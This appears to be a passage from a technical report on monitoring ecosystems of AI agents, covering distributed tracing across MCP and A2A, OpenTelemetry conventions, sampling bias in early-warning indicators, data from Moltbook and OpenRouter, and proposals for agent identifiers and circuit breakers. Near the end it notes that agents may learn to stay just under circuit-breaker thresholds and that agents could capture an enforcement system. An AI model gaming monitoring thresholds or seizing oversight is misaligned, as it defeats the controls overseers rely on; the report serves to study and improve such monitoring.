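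Needless automatic responses disrupted the load balancers. Their health checks began testing new servers before the servers' network settings had arrived. Healthy equipment failed one check and passed the next, so the software repeatedly removed it from service and put it back. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole groups of machines out of service. For some customers, the remaining machines could not carry the load. Monitoring detected the problem after 82 minutes. Engineers switched off the failover 2 hours and 44 minutes later, which ended the connection errors. Counting how often each machine's status flipped might have exposed the fault sooner, because broken machines seldom recover and fail again every few moments.

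AWS disabled the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the problem. It also announced a cap on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover, and a limit on incoming work that tightens as the queue grows. The cap restricts failover, itself an automatic safeguard, and would keep most healthy machines in service when the health checks are wrong. It would also leave some broken machines in service during a real failure.

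## Tracing the actions of language-model agents

AWS's engineers needed 50 minutes to find the cause of the October 2025 outage, even though AWS owned all the systems involved. A task that passes between agents is harder to follow because each operator records only its own part of the task. Distributed tracing joins these records by giving each task an identifier that travels with it from program to program.

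### Trace IDs, spans and parent links

Tracing took its present form in Dapper, an internal Google system. A single Google web search could involve thousands of machines. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) reports that even experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about why a search was slow.

Dapper assigns each request a random number, the trace ID. It records each piece of work for that request as a span, with a name, a start and end time, an ID and the ID of its parent, the span that caused it. The root span has no parent. An analyst can rebuild the whole tree of calls by following the parent links. Google also combined many of these trees into a map of which services depended on which, because the dependencies changed too often to read them from configuration files. Several of the methods for choosing sentinel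 nodes need a map like this.

Google could trace almost everything because it put the tracing code in the few software libraries that nearly all its programs used to communicate. Only 73 of its thousands of applications needed manual changes to pass the ID along. Agents from different companies don't share such libraries, so they need a common format.

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the body that sets web standards, supplies one. A program adds a line called traceparent to the header of each web request it sends. The line has four fields:

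| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | The version of the format |
| Trace ID | 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c | The whole task |
| Parent ID | b7ad6b7169203331 | The caller's current span |
| Flags | 01 | The caller may have recorded this request |

The program that receives the request keeps the trace ID and opens a new span with the caller's span as its parent. When it calls another program, it sends the same trace ID with its own span as the parent.

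The parent links also help when clocks disagree. A request can't arrive before the caller sends it, so Dapper's analysis tools use the caller's timestamps to put limits on the receiver's. This works only within a trace, so an analyst ordering events from unrelated traces still needs synchronized clocks, as the investigators of the 2003 blackout did.

### One task across two companies

Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a trip. The agent calls a language model, a flight-search tool and a hotel company's agent. It connects to the tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and to the hotel company's agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for communication between agents.

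| Step | How the trace ID travels | Where the link can break |
|---|---|---|
| The user's agent starts work | The agent's program creates it | The operator has not switched tracing on |
| The agent calls the model | In a web header | The model provider keeps its own records of the work inside the call |
| The agent calls the flight tool | In a metadata field of the MCP message | The tool server's software does not read that field |
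| The agent calls the hotel's agent | In a web header | A program along the way drops the header, or the hotel company starts a new trace |

If the trace breaks at the last step, the hotel agent's work gets a different trace ID. If that agent then calls the same flight tool, the tool's owner will see two calls that seem unrelated, although one task caused both. With thousands of such tasks, the owner could mistake agents' effects on one another for rising user demand.

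For the MCP step, the Model Context Protocol project has documented which metadata keys carry the trace ID, because traces would break if each library chose its own names. According to *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, a change to one of the protocol's libraries, the specification released on 28 July 2026 reserves these keys. Software support is uneven. Kludex (2026), who added tracing to the protocol's Python library, notes that the tracing records nothing until the user configures it. According to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, version 2 of the Python library forwards the trace ID automatically, but servers on version 1 need a patch.

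The A2A protocol recommends tracing but does not require it, so an agent that drops the tracing header still complies. In guidance from June 2025, the A2A project said that clients and servers "should" take part in distributed tracing and pass the trace ID on in HTTP headers. A March 2026 copy of later guidance, *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, uses the same word.

Traces sometimes break by accident. In *fix*, a proposed repair to the agent-hosting software kagent, the developer syn-zhu (2026) found that kagent's controller was dropping web headers on their way to the agents, including traceparent, which carries the trace ID. The repair also had to change kagent's Python code so that agents could read the ID when it did arrive, because either fault alone would have broken the trace.

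Services also break traces deliberately. A company that receives the same trace ID on several requests can link them and may learn something about the caller, so W3C allows a service to restart the trace, though it asks services to do so rarely. Outsiders can also abuse the header by marking every request for recording, which overloads the tracing system, or by forging IDs that collide with real ones. Companies will have more reason to restart traces if more information travels with them. For example, a group working on Kubernetes, software for running programs across many servers, has proposed sending an identifier for the user who gave the agent its authority.

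Even if the trace ID is unbroken, the hotel company's spans stay in its own storage, and someone would have to collect both halves of the record. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional A2A extension that partly solves this. An agent returns a log with its answer, listing the tools and other agents it called. If those agents also support the extension, their logs can be nested inside the first one. But the hotel company would have to agree to reveal its agent's steps, and A2A's designers assumed that many agents would be opaque to one another.

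### What the AI conventions record

Companies that want to combine their spans also have to agree on names for what the spans contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for telemetry formats and software, is developing such names for generative AI. Its conventions define these main kinds of span:

| Span | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Invoke agent | One run of an agent, with separate versions for an agent on a remote service and one inside the same program |
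| Invoke workflow | A run of a larger process, which may involve several agents |
| Chat | One call to a model |
| Execute tool | One use of a tool |
| MCP client and MCP server | The two ends of one MCP request, such as a tool call |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets a requirement level for each field a program can record. For an agent run, only the type of operation and the model provider are always required. The program should add the agent's name, ID and version, the requested model and the conversation ID when it has them, and the type of error if the run fails. The document also recommends recording the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the model that answered and the reason it stopped.

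Traces omit the text of messages and the system instructions unless the operator opts in. Dapper took the same approach, storing the names of calls but not their contents. Without the text, analysts cannot compute how similar agents' outputs are, and retries are harder to recognize. When an agent retries a failed tool call, the trace shows two tool spans in the same run. To tell a retry from a new request, an analyst needs the arguments of both calls, and OpenTelemetry's field list, *Gen AI*, warns that these may be sensitive. An operator could instead record a keyed hash of the arguments, a short code that is the same for identical arguments and hard to reverse without the key.

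The list has no field for money spent or for queue length, which is probably the most useful observable for a shared service. An analyst can estimate spending from token counts and prices, but a service's owner would have to add queue length as a custom field.

### Whether the conventions are stable

OpenTelemetry's GenAI semantic conventions were still marked "Development" and had no official release on 21 August 2026, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. OpenTelemetry (2026) had created a separate repository for them on 5 May, and in June its front page still listed no releases. By November, the old documentation contained only a notice that the conventions had moved. Contrary to these records, Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported on 22 June that the conventions had become a stable standard. Shah also describes a field called gen_ai.system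 as part of the new standard, although the project had replaced it in version 1.37, according to a release history by the database company Greptime (2026).

Every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed OpenTelemetry's AI conventions. OpenTelemetry says that software written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep sending the old names unless its user chooses the new ones, so two operators can record the same action under different names. If one of them switches to the new names in the middle of a measurement window, that operator's series under the old name drops to zero, which an analyst could mistake for a collapse in activity. Recording the version with the data would prevent this mistake.

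### How broken links hide instability

If each operator forwards the trace ID with probability q, independently of the others, the ID gets through a chain that requires k operators to forward it with probability qᵏ.

| Chance that each operator forwards the ID | 3 operators | 5 operators | 10 operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 95% | 90% |

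These probabilities are assumptions, since nobody appears to have measured how often operators forward the ID. Real breaks would also be less evenly spread, because a popular product that always drops the header would break only the chains that pass through it, but all of them. Either way, long chains are the most likely to break, and disturbances spread furthest along them.

Broken links also distort the branching ratio n, which an analyst with complete traces can read off as the share of calls that have a parent. When a link breaks, the triggered call looks like a new task from outside. If each link survives with probability q, then

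estimated n = q · true n

If n is 0.9, there are 10 calls per outside request. With q at 0.8, the estimate of n is 0.72, which implies only 3.6 calls per request. When n reaches 1 and the system becomes unstable, the estimate is still only 0.8, so an operator who waits for the estimate to approach 1 will get no warning.

The operator could correct for this by measuring q, for example by sending test tasks through the chain and counting how many come back with their trace ID intact. A company that restarts traces for privacy could also mark each new root as a continuation of outside work, which would keep the count of triggered calls correct without revealing where the calls came from.

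### How sampling hides a change in variance

Recording every request can slow a busy service. In a test on Google's web search, Sigelman and colleagues found that tracing all requests increased average response time by 16.3% and reduced throughput by 1.5%. Tracing one request in 16 increased response time by 2.1%, which was within measurement error. The first production version of Dapper, Google's tracing system, kept one trace in 1,024. That was enough to find slow services, because any important pattern in a busy system occurs thousands of times.

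It is not enough for computing an indicator from counts. Let m be the mean number of calls in an interval and v the variance of that number. If the tracing system keeps each call with probability r, the kept count varies for two reasons. The true fluctuations shrink by a factor of r, so they contribute r²v to the variance. The random choice of which calls to keep adds r(1 − r) for each call. Together,

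variance of the kept count = r²v + r(1 − r)m

Suppose a service receives an average of 10,000 calls a second, with a variance of 40,000, and tracing keeps a fraction r = 0.001 of them. The variance of the kept count is then 10.03, of which 0.04 comes from variation in the calls and 9.99 from sampling. If the true variance doubles to 80,000, the variance of the kept count rises only to 10.07. Under Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's detection rule, an analyst with the full counts could detect the doubling from 72 independent one-second readings in each period. With the sampled counts, the analyst would need about 2 million readings in each period, which would take more than three weeks. Even if tracing kept one call in five, sampling noise would make up half of the kept count's variance before the doubling.

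A program can avoid this problem by counting totals before sampling. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* defines such measurements, including how long each operation takes, separately from traces. A program can update them on every call, whether or not it keeps the trace. But by default, OpenTelemetry's software sends metrics only once a minute, and an average over a minute retains only about 8% of a fluctuation that fades in 200 milliseconds. The Tennessee Valley Authority's method of computing the statistic on the spot and exporting only the result would avoid this loss.

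Some sampling methods create misleading trends. Google was replacing the fixed sampling rate in Dapper, its tracing system, with an adaptive one that keeps a smaller share of traces as traffic grows. It aims for a constant number per second, so the count stays almost flat even during a surge. Dapper stores the sampling probability with each trace, so an analyst can correct the totals but can't recover the detail in the discarded traces. Another common method waits until a request is finished and keeps its trace only if the request was slow or failed. Average response times computed from those traces will make the service always look close to failure.

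Sampling distorts the branching ratio much less, provided the system keeps or discards whole traces. At one trace in 1,000, the same service would still keep about 600 calls a minute. That is enough to estimate the share of calls that have a parent to within roughly two percentage points, or somewhat less precisely because calls in the same trace tend to be alike. The sample would also capture most of the busy links in a map of dependencies. A link that carries 3,000 separate tasks has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample, but one that carries 100 has only about a 10% chance.

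To keep a whole trace, every program that handles it must make the same choice about whether to record it. Dapper converts the trace ID into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the trace if that number is below a set limit, so machines make the same choice without communicating. If two companies each independently kept a random one in 1,000 traces, only one trace in a million would be kept by both. Using the same rule on the same ID would solve this, but W3C found no consensus among tracing companies on how to sample.

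### Tracing every step of an agent

Agents are slow enough that their operators may not need to sample traces. At the pace of the coding agents that Zhu and colleagues studied, about 20 calls in 4.3 minutes, a thousand agents running continuously would produce about 80 spans a second. At Dapper's average of 426 bytes per span, that comes to 3 gigabytes a day, and even spans ten times as large would be cheap to store. Storing message text would add far more data. Sampling is mainly necessary at the busy services that agents call.

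An operator can also trace agents without changing their code. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recorded agents from the operating system, matching their encrypted exchanges with a model to the programs they started and the files they opened. The reported performance overhead was under 3%. The method detected bottlenecks between cooperating agents and agents stuck in wasteful loops, but it covers only the machines where the operator installs it.

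Traces also need to arrive in time for a warning. Half of Dapper's data reached the central store within 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time, the slowest 2% could take many hours. If load can push a service over its threshold in ten seconds, a warning computed from centrally stored traces will come too late. Google's engineers could query machines directly to get individual traces within seconds, but not system-wide summaries.

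### Using traces to explain failures

Traces have been more useful for explaining problems than for predicting them. One Google advertising team estimated that data from Dapper, Google's tracing system, helped it cut response times about a hundredfold. Failures among language-model agents are harder to explain, because an agent can pass on a wrong answer even when every call technically succeeds.

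Two studies from 2025 tested whether language models could find such mistakes. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the decisive step was right 14.2% of the time. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues) annotated 841 errors in 148 agent traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at identifying both the type and the location of the errors. Today's models are much stronger and would probably do better. But both studies gave the models the full text of the agents' work, which the OpenTelemetry conventions leave out by default.

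Parent links also miss effects that pass through a shared queue. Sigelman and colleagues point out that when other requests delay a request, those other requests belong to different traces. If a program handles several requests as a batch, Dapper attributes the work to just one of them. Sigelman and colleagues suggest that programs add queue sizes to their spans.

This would also give the service's owner a usable indicator. A count shrinks when the tracing system discards calls, but each kept span would still show the full queue length when its call arrived. For the service with 10,000 calls a second, keeping one call in 1,000 would provide a reading about every 100 milliseconds, often enough to follow a queue that recovers in 200 milliseconds. The readings would come at irregular times and more often during bursts, so the owner would need to use their timestamps to give equal periods equal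 weight.

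## Who can observe AI agents across operators

Even perfect tracing covers only the operators who take part in it. Observing the others requires data from the companies whose models, networks, tools and platforms many operators share.

### Seven vantage points

The entries below describe typical arrangements, and individual companies differ.

| Vantage point | Visible activity | Time resolution | Blind spots | Public data |
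|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Text of requests and replies, including the tool calls a model asks for | Each request | Other providers' models; often, whether a tool call had any effect | Occasional studies |
| Model-routing services | Timing, size and delay of requests to many providers | Each request | Requests that go straight to a provider | Weekly totals, some research data |
| Cloud and network companies | Connections, traffic volumes, failures | Milliseconds | Contents of traffic they cannot decrypt; which agent sent it | Traffic summaries, outage reports |
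| Tool servers | Every call to their own tools | Milliseconds | The rest of the task | Very little |
| Tool registries | Available tools and downloads | Days to months | Whether anyone uses a downloaded tool | Most of it |
| Payment networks | Amount, time and parties of each payment | Seconds or less | The reason for a payment; often, whether an agent made it | Totals, except on public blockchains, which show every transaction |
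| Public platforms that agents use | Posts, comments, code changes | Seconds | Agents' instructions and their activity elsewhere | A great deal, with limits on bulk collection |
| Services that agents act on | Every call that arrives, queues, errors | Milliseconds | Agents' other activity; calls that someone blocked on the way | Very little |

(Tool servers and registries have separate rows because their data differ so much.)

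The most detailed data are mostly private. Anyone can look up a monthly download count, but a month is about 13 million times as long as the 200 milliseconds one service takes to recover.

A service's owner can observe its queue better than anyone else, but sees only the calls that reach the service. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), researchers sent AI agents and simpler automated programs to test websites they had built. Cloudflare blocked 61 of the 1,449 visits before they reached the researchers' servers. If a network company like Cloudflare blocked many more calls during a surge, the service's logs could show demand falling while it was rising.

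Model providers can see the tool calls their models make but may not see what happens next. Anthropic analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic and found that almost half were for software engineering and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Because Anthropic sampled calls individually, the data can't show what any call led to. Anthropic also could not tell whether the financial trades its model ordered took place. A payment network would see that a trade's payment went through, but probably not that an agent had ordered the trade.

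### A count of 177,000 tools

The largest public survey of agents' tools uses registry data. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute searched the code-hosting site GitHub and the registry Smithery for servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. Stein removed duplicates, entries that no user had starred and entries that were not tool servers, which reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

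A language model sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Human checkers agreed with the model's classifications 81% of the time. Stein also had monthly download counts for 3,854 of the servers.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
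| Monthly downloads of tool servers | 0.08 million (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| Share of new servers that AI helped to write | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

These figures describe which tools agents could use but give little information about what agents do with them. Each download is an installation, such as when someone adds a tool server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine. A company that rebuilds its machines every night could produce 30 downloads a month from one agent, while an agent that installs a tool once and calls it a million times produces one. Tools that run on remote servers need no download, so the counts omit them. Stein also treats each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, so the 65% is not the share of agents' calls that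 change something.

The survey data do not show whether two agents are using the same service at the same moment, as they would in a retry storm. The survey is better suited to choosing where to monitor more closely, because public tools can appear before AI companies release their own. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. A financial regulator could similarly use the growth in payment tools to decide which companies to ask for detailed records.

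Stein expects this method to become less informative as agents switch to general-purpose tools. Installing a web browser for an agent reveals almost nothing about what the agent will do with it. The method would stop working if agents wrote their own tools as needed.

### What a routing service records

The company OpenRouter forwards requests from millions of users to hundreds of models, so it can compare providers in a way that no single provider can. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenRouter's records, which include each request's time, model, the company running the model, number of tokens and delay. The records also show whether the user cancelled the request and whether it involved tools. The researchers had no access to the text of any request.

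These records would work well for a warning indicator. Delay reflects the length of the provider's queue, and a rise in cancellations could mean that clients are giving up. If two companies run the same model, OpenRouter might also see traffic move from one to the other when the first slows down. However, Aubakirova and colleagues mostly published weekly totals.

For *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) licensed more detailed OpenRouter data, broken down by user, day and model. They counted a response's tokens as agentic if the response ended with a tool call.

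| Month | Total tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| March 2026 | 76.9 | 50.6% |
| June 2026 | 188.3 | 63.8% |
| September 2026 (first 27 days) | 483.3 | 76.8% |

Agentic traffic grew about 200-fold in a year, or roughly 11% a week, but weekly growth had a standard deviation of about 36% over the whole period that Borri and colleagues studied. A week in which traffic fell by almost a quarter would therefore be only one standard deviation below the average, so an alarm based on the weekly total would miss all but the largest failures.

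The total also doesn't show why traffic changes. In June 2025, agentic traffic fell by nearly half while total traffic barely moved. A large customer may have left, a price may have risen, or some agents may have stopped working. Telling these explanations apart would require at least daily records of individual users, and probably data on delays and cancellations too. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the tokens that people and companies use worldwide.

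### Collecting data from Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is unusual because outsiders can read what the agents write to one another. Agents post and comment through an API, an interface for programs, and researchers used the same API to collect the data. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that the API allowed about 100 requests a minute and returned about 100 comments per request, so the researchers got only a sample of the comments in the longest discussions.

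The timing of collection also mattered. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) merged three collections: their own weekly one, another group's daily archive, and a full crawl of the site in mid-June. Of the 13.5 million posts and comments, 65% appeared in only one of the three. About 283,000 survived only in the daily archive. Where someone had deleted a post before the June crawl, the crawl found only an empty marker.

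Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used a shorter record to ask how many accounts people were really running. The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Last day covered | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 10 February | 226,938 | 11.6% of the platform's count |
| *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* | 29 March | 92.8% of the platform's count | 78.8% |
| Lai and colleagues | 15 June | About 92% | About 58% |

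The posts can't be the complete public record that Li describes. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) puts the platform's total at about 717,500 posts two days earlier and covers 51.7% of them, or roughly 371,000. Lai and colleagues also have fewer comments than the study that stopped in March, about 10.4 million against 11.3 million, even though their record runs eleven weeks longer. Deletions and limits on long discussions could both have contributed. Splicing these datasets together would probably produce false jumps in activity.

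### How far people distorted the Moltbook data

Moltbook's headline figure of 1.5 million agents was misleading. Security researchers at Wiz found that about 17,000 people had registered them, according to Li. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) reports that the site created an agent automatically when an owner registered, which is why many agents never posted. By mid-June, Lai and colleagues had found posts or comments from only 181,585 agents.

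To separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting, Li used the timing of posts. Many agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more. Li's measure is

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

A perfectly regular account scores 0. Li called accounts below 0.5 autonomous and accounts above 1 human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of accounts had too few posts to classify.

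The 54.8% figure is weak evidence because an agent can post irregularly without human help. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. The coefficient of variation of the time between its posts is √(1 − p), which is 0.71 if it posts half the times it wakes. The coefficient falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes.

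A long outage matters even more. Li reports that Moltbook shut down for 44 hours after a security breach, though the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. An agent that made 20 posts exactly four hours apart, except for one 44-hour gap, would score 1.46 and count as human-influenced unless the analyst removed the gap. The autonomous group probably includes some scripts on faster timers, because its members posted a median of 11.3 times a day, while an agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time can post only six times a day.

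Li relies on the shutdown to validate the method. Owners had to log every agent in again, and Li reports that irregular accounts returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. But Li writes elsewhere that the regular agents resumed before people re-engaged. Li also acknowledges not knowing the true status of any account.

The evidence for a few very active scripts is much better. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li thinks one person ran all four, although their comments varied enough to suggest several people. These comments made up 32% of Li's early sample, but that sample was so incomplete that they could be as little as 3.4% of all comments on the site up to 10 February. Their share of the sample then fell to 0.5%, perhaps partly because Li gathered comments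 mainly from busy posts after 5 February, and the four accounts had mostly targeted unpopular ones.

A Hawkes model fitted to this activity would have given badly misleading results. The four accounts usually commented within about 12 minutes of a post appearing, so the model would have counted their comments as agents' reactions to other agents, and a few scripts would have raised the branching ratio. It is still unknown how many ordinary accounts had people steering them. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* concludes that outsiders can't tell whether an account is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one.

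### Estimating what lies out of view

Moltbook published its own totals, but nobody has such a count for agents that interact through many services. An observer of those agents therefore has to estimate how much is missing from their data.

Suppose a share c of agents, chosen at random, send telemetry to one observer. The observer has data from both agents in a communicating pair with probability c², and from at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − c)².

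| Agents that send telemetry | Links observed from both ends | Links observed from at least one end |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 30% | 9% | 51% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 70% | 49% | 91% |

An observer can count messages and time replies with records from only one side of an exchange. Tracing a disturbance from agent to agent is harder, because only an agent's own records are likely to show that an incoming message caused an outgoing one. If 30% of agents report, the observer can trace a disturbance through one agent 30% of the time, but through three agents in a row only 2.7% of the time.

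In practice, the agents that report telemetry would not be a random sample. If one company instruments all its agents and they mostly talk to each other, the observer will see both ends of many links within the company but few links between operators. A platform that relays most messages could reveal far more by reporting than an ordinary agent could.

Two overlapping vantage points can also provide an estimate of how many agents exist. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose one vantage point covers 4,000 agents, another covers 3,000, and 600 appear in both. The first therefore covers 600/3,000, or 20%, of the agents at the second. If the two are independent, it also covers 20% of all agents, so the total is

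N = (4,000 × 3,000)/600 = 20,000

Together, the two cover 6,400 agents, which leaves 13,600 out of view. The standard error from chance alone is only about 700.

Assuming that the two vantage points are independent is a much larger source of error. Busy agents are likely to appear at both, which makes the estimate too low. If an agent at the first vantage point is twice as likely as other agents to appear at the second, the same counts imply 36,000 agents. The estimate can also be too high. If the vantage points are two model providers, an agent that uses one has less need of the other, and if it is half as likely to appear there, the counts imply 12,000 agents.

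The method also requires matching agents correctly. If the observer fails to recognize a fifth of the 600 shared agents, the overlap falls to 480 and the estimate rises to 25,000. Agents that avoid both vantage points are left out of the estimate.

### Agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring

A common identifier would make that matching much easier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, examines three measures. Agent identifiers would indicate whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Activity logs would record its actions, and real-time monitoring would check them as they happen. More intrusive versions of each measure provide more information.

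*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) separates identity into parts. Identity binding verifies who a person or company is and links an agent to them. An agent ID holds information about one running copy of an agent, and certification provides assurance about how that copy behaves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also calls for identifiers for individual copies, because an identifier for a model or product would not show which of a thousand identical agents acted. It proposes logs that cover the whole chain of actions and handovers, which would require trace IDs that persist across companies.

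Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose the most extensive system. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, worry that many limited agents could together acquire the abilities of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do. They propose that agents trade with one another in a controlled market with these features:

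- Each agent has an unforgeable cryptographic identifier in a central directory, tied to its owner's verified legal identity.
- A log that nobody can alter unnoticed records transactions and decisions.
- Monitoring programs track signs of risk across the whole market, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents.
- Circuit breakers respond in steps, from higher fees or rate limits for some agents to a pause of all non-essential activity.

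Some identifiers are already in use. Coding agents often add their names to their changes on GitHub, and Stein used such labels to find tool servers that AI had helped to write. But developers can leave the label out, so Stein's counts are too low. Moltbook tied agents more firmly to people by requiring each owner to claim an agent through an account on the social network X. These links become less reliable over time because they depend on another company's accounts. When Lai and colleagues looked up 1,494 of the accounts in August 2026, 213 had been renamed, deleted or suspended.

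The same lookup shows why privacy is a serious objection. For about $15, the researchers followed links from owners' profiles and found usable email addresses for the owners of 58 agents. They had ethical approval and used the addresses only for invitations, but a stalker or a competitor could run the same lookup. An identifier that worked on every service would expose more, since it could link a person's purchases, messages and work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests showing the identity only to authorized parties, or revealing only that a real person is responsible. An agent could also use a different identifier on each service, but observers would then need a private matching method to recognize it across services.

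Identifiers would also concentrate power. Whoever runs the central directory could exclude a rival's agents or watch everyone's trade. Tomašev and colleagues call this the risk of capture and warn that powerful people or a group of agents could take over the enforcement system and turn it against others. Several independent overseers would reduce the risk, but each would have less of the data unless they shared it.

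Evasion is the hardest of these problems, because the operators most likely to cause harm have the most reason not to register. Registered agents can evade monitoring too. If a circuit breaker triggers at 1,000 transactions a minute, agents may learn to stay at 990. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the thresholds secret and changing them. This would make the thresholds harder to game, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the overseer applied the rules fairly, which adds to the concern about power.

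Many useful measurements avoid these objections because they don't require identities. A service can estimate how long its queue takes to recover without knowing who sent any call. Identifiers matter more when an analyst wants to count agents, map their connections, or find out whether a surge comes from a thousand operators or one. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no technical standard covers delegation to an agent from beginning to end, so a common identifier is probably not coming soon.

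### Whether anyone computes a warning

Nobody appears to publish stability warnings for ecosystems of AI agents. Stein's survey feeds a monitoring project that the UK AI Security Institute runs with the Bank of England, but it tracks the spread of tools month by month. Stein lists more relevant metrics as future work, including agents' share of financial transactions, how closely their actions correlate, and early signs of stress in payment systems. Tomašev and colleagues leave the choice of risk indicators open and say that many of their proposed measures are not fully developed yet.

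Lai and colleagues came closest to a population-wide indicator by measuring similarity among 30,076 active Moltbook agents. For each week, they measured how close in meaning an agent's posts and comments were to the most similar ones by other agents. Over the weeks, agents became slightly more alike, and each agent's own output became less varied. The study analyzed past data rather than monitoring agents live, and there is no independent evidence that this trend leads to a tipping point.

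Model providers and cloud companies may compute indicators privately for their own systems, with much better time resolution. These indicators could show trouble in a provider's own queues, but they would not detect a feedback loop that runs through a competitor's model, a payment network and a third company's tool.

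## When agents and model versions change during measurement

An indicator compares a system with its own past. If operators replace agents, models or tools between two measurement windows, the comparison partly measures the effect of the replacement, no matter how much data each window contains.

### The turnover limit

Detecting a halved recovery rate from variance takes two windows of 117 recovery times each. Both have to fit between changes in the population, so

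longest recovery time = time between changes / (2 × 117)

If versions change once a week, an analyst can follow only processes that recover in under about 43 minutes. The limit is 70 minutes with the more lenient test, which needs 72 recovery times per window. Faster sampling doesn't raise either limit.

The service that recovers in 200 milliseconds needs only 47 seconds of data for both windows, so weekly changes to agents or models hardly affect the measurement. A disturbance that passes from agent to agent and takes an hour to fade needs almost ten days of data, so at least one weekly change would occur during the measurement.

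### How a rollout imitates a warning

Suppose agents on an old version make an average of 10 tool calls per task and agents on a new version make 14. Within each version, the standard deviation is 2, so the variance is 4. An analyst pools the counts from all agents while a share p of them runs the new version.

Let d be the difference between the two averages, here 4. The old version's average lies pd below the overall average, and the new version's lies (1 − p)d above it. Weighting the squared distances by the two shares gives the variance that the mixture adds:

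(1 − p) · (pd)² + p · ((1 − p)d)² = p(1 − p)d²

It peaks at d²/4, when half the agents have switched. The last column of the table assumes that the analyst follows each agent from task to task and subtracts one common average from all readings, and that an agent's successive readings have a correlation of 0.61.

| Agents on the new version | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.61 |
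| 10% | 5.4 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 7 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 7 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 4 | 0.61 |

A halved recovery rate would double the variance and raise this autocorrelation to 0.78, so halfway through the rollout the two are almost impossible to tell apart. The usual advice to look for a rise in both indicators fails here, because the difference between versions persists from one task to the next. (If each reading came from a different random agent, the variance would rise without the autocorrelation.)

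The shape of the rise in variance may not distinguish a rollout from an approaching fold either. Variance rises faster and faster near a fold, whereas a rollout at an even pace adds variance more and more slowly until the halfway point. But companies often release software in stages, and going from 1% of agents to 5% and then 25% at regular intervals would also make variance rise faster and faster.

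Version changes also affect shared observables such as queue length. A new version that makes more calls lengthens the average queue, but *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems* (2026) points out that both indicators require a constant average. A steady rise of D in the average during a window by itself adds D²/12 to the variance.

### How often models and tools change

Release dates give a lower limit on turnover. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date on which each current model could retire. The date for Claude Opus 4.7 is exactly one year after its release on 16 April 2026. If the other models' dates are also one year after release, Anthropic released models on at least 12 dates between 5 February and 9 November 2026, or about once every 25 days.

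OpenAI's *Changelog* and the tracking site endoflife.date show five release dates for OpenAI's general-purpose models between 3 September and 17 November. Together, the two companies released new models on nine dates between 1 September and 17 November, about ten days apart on average.

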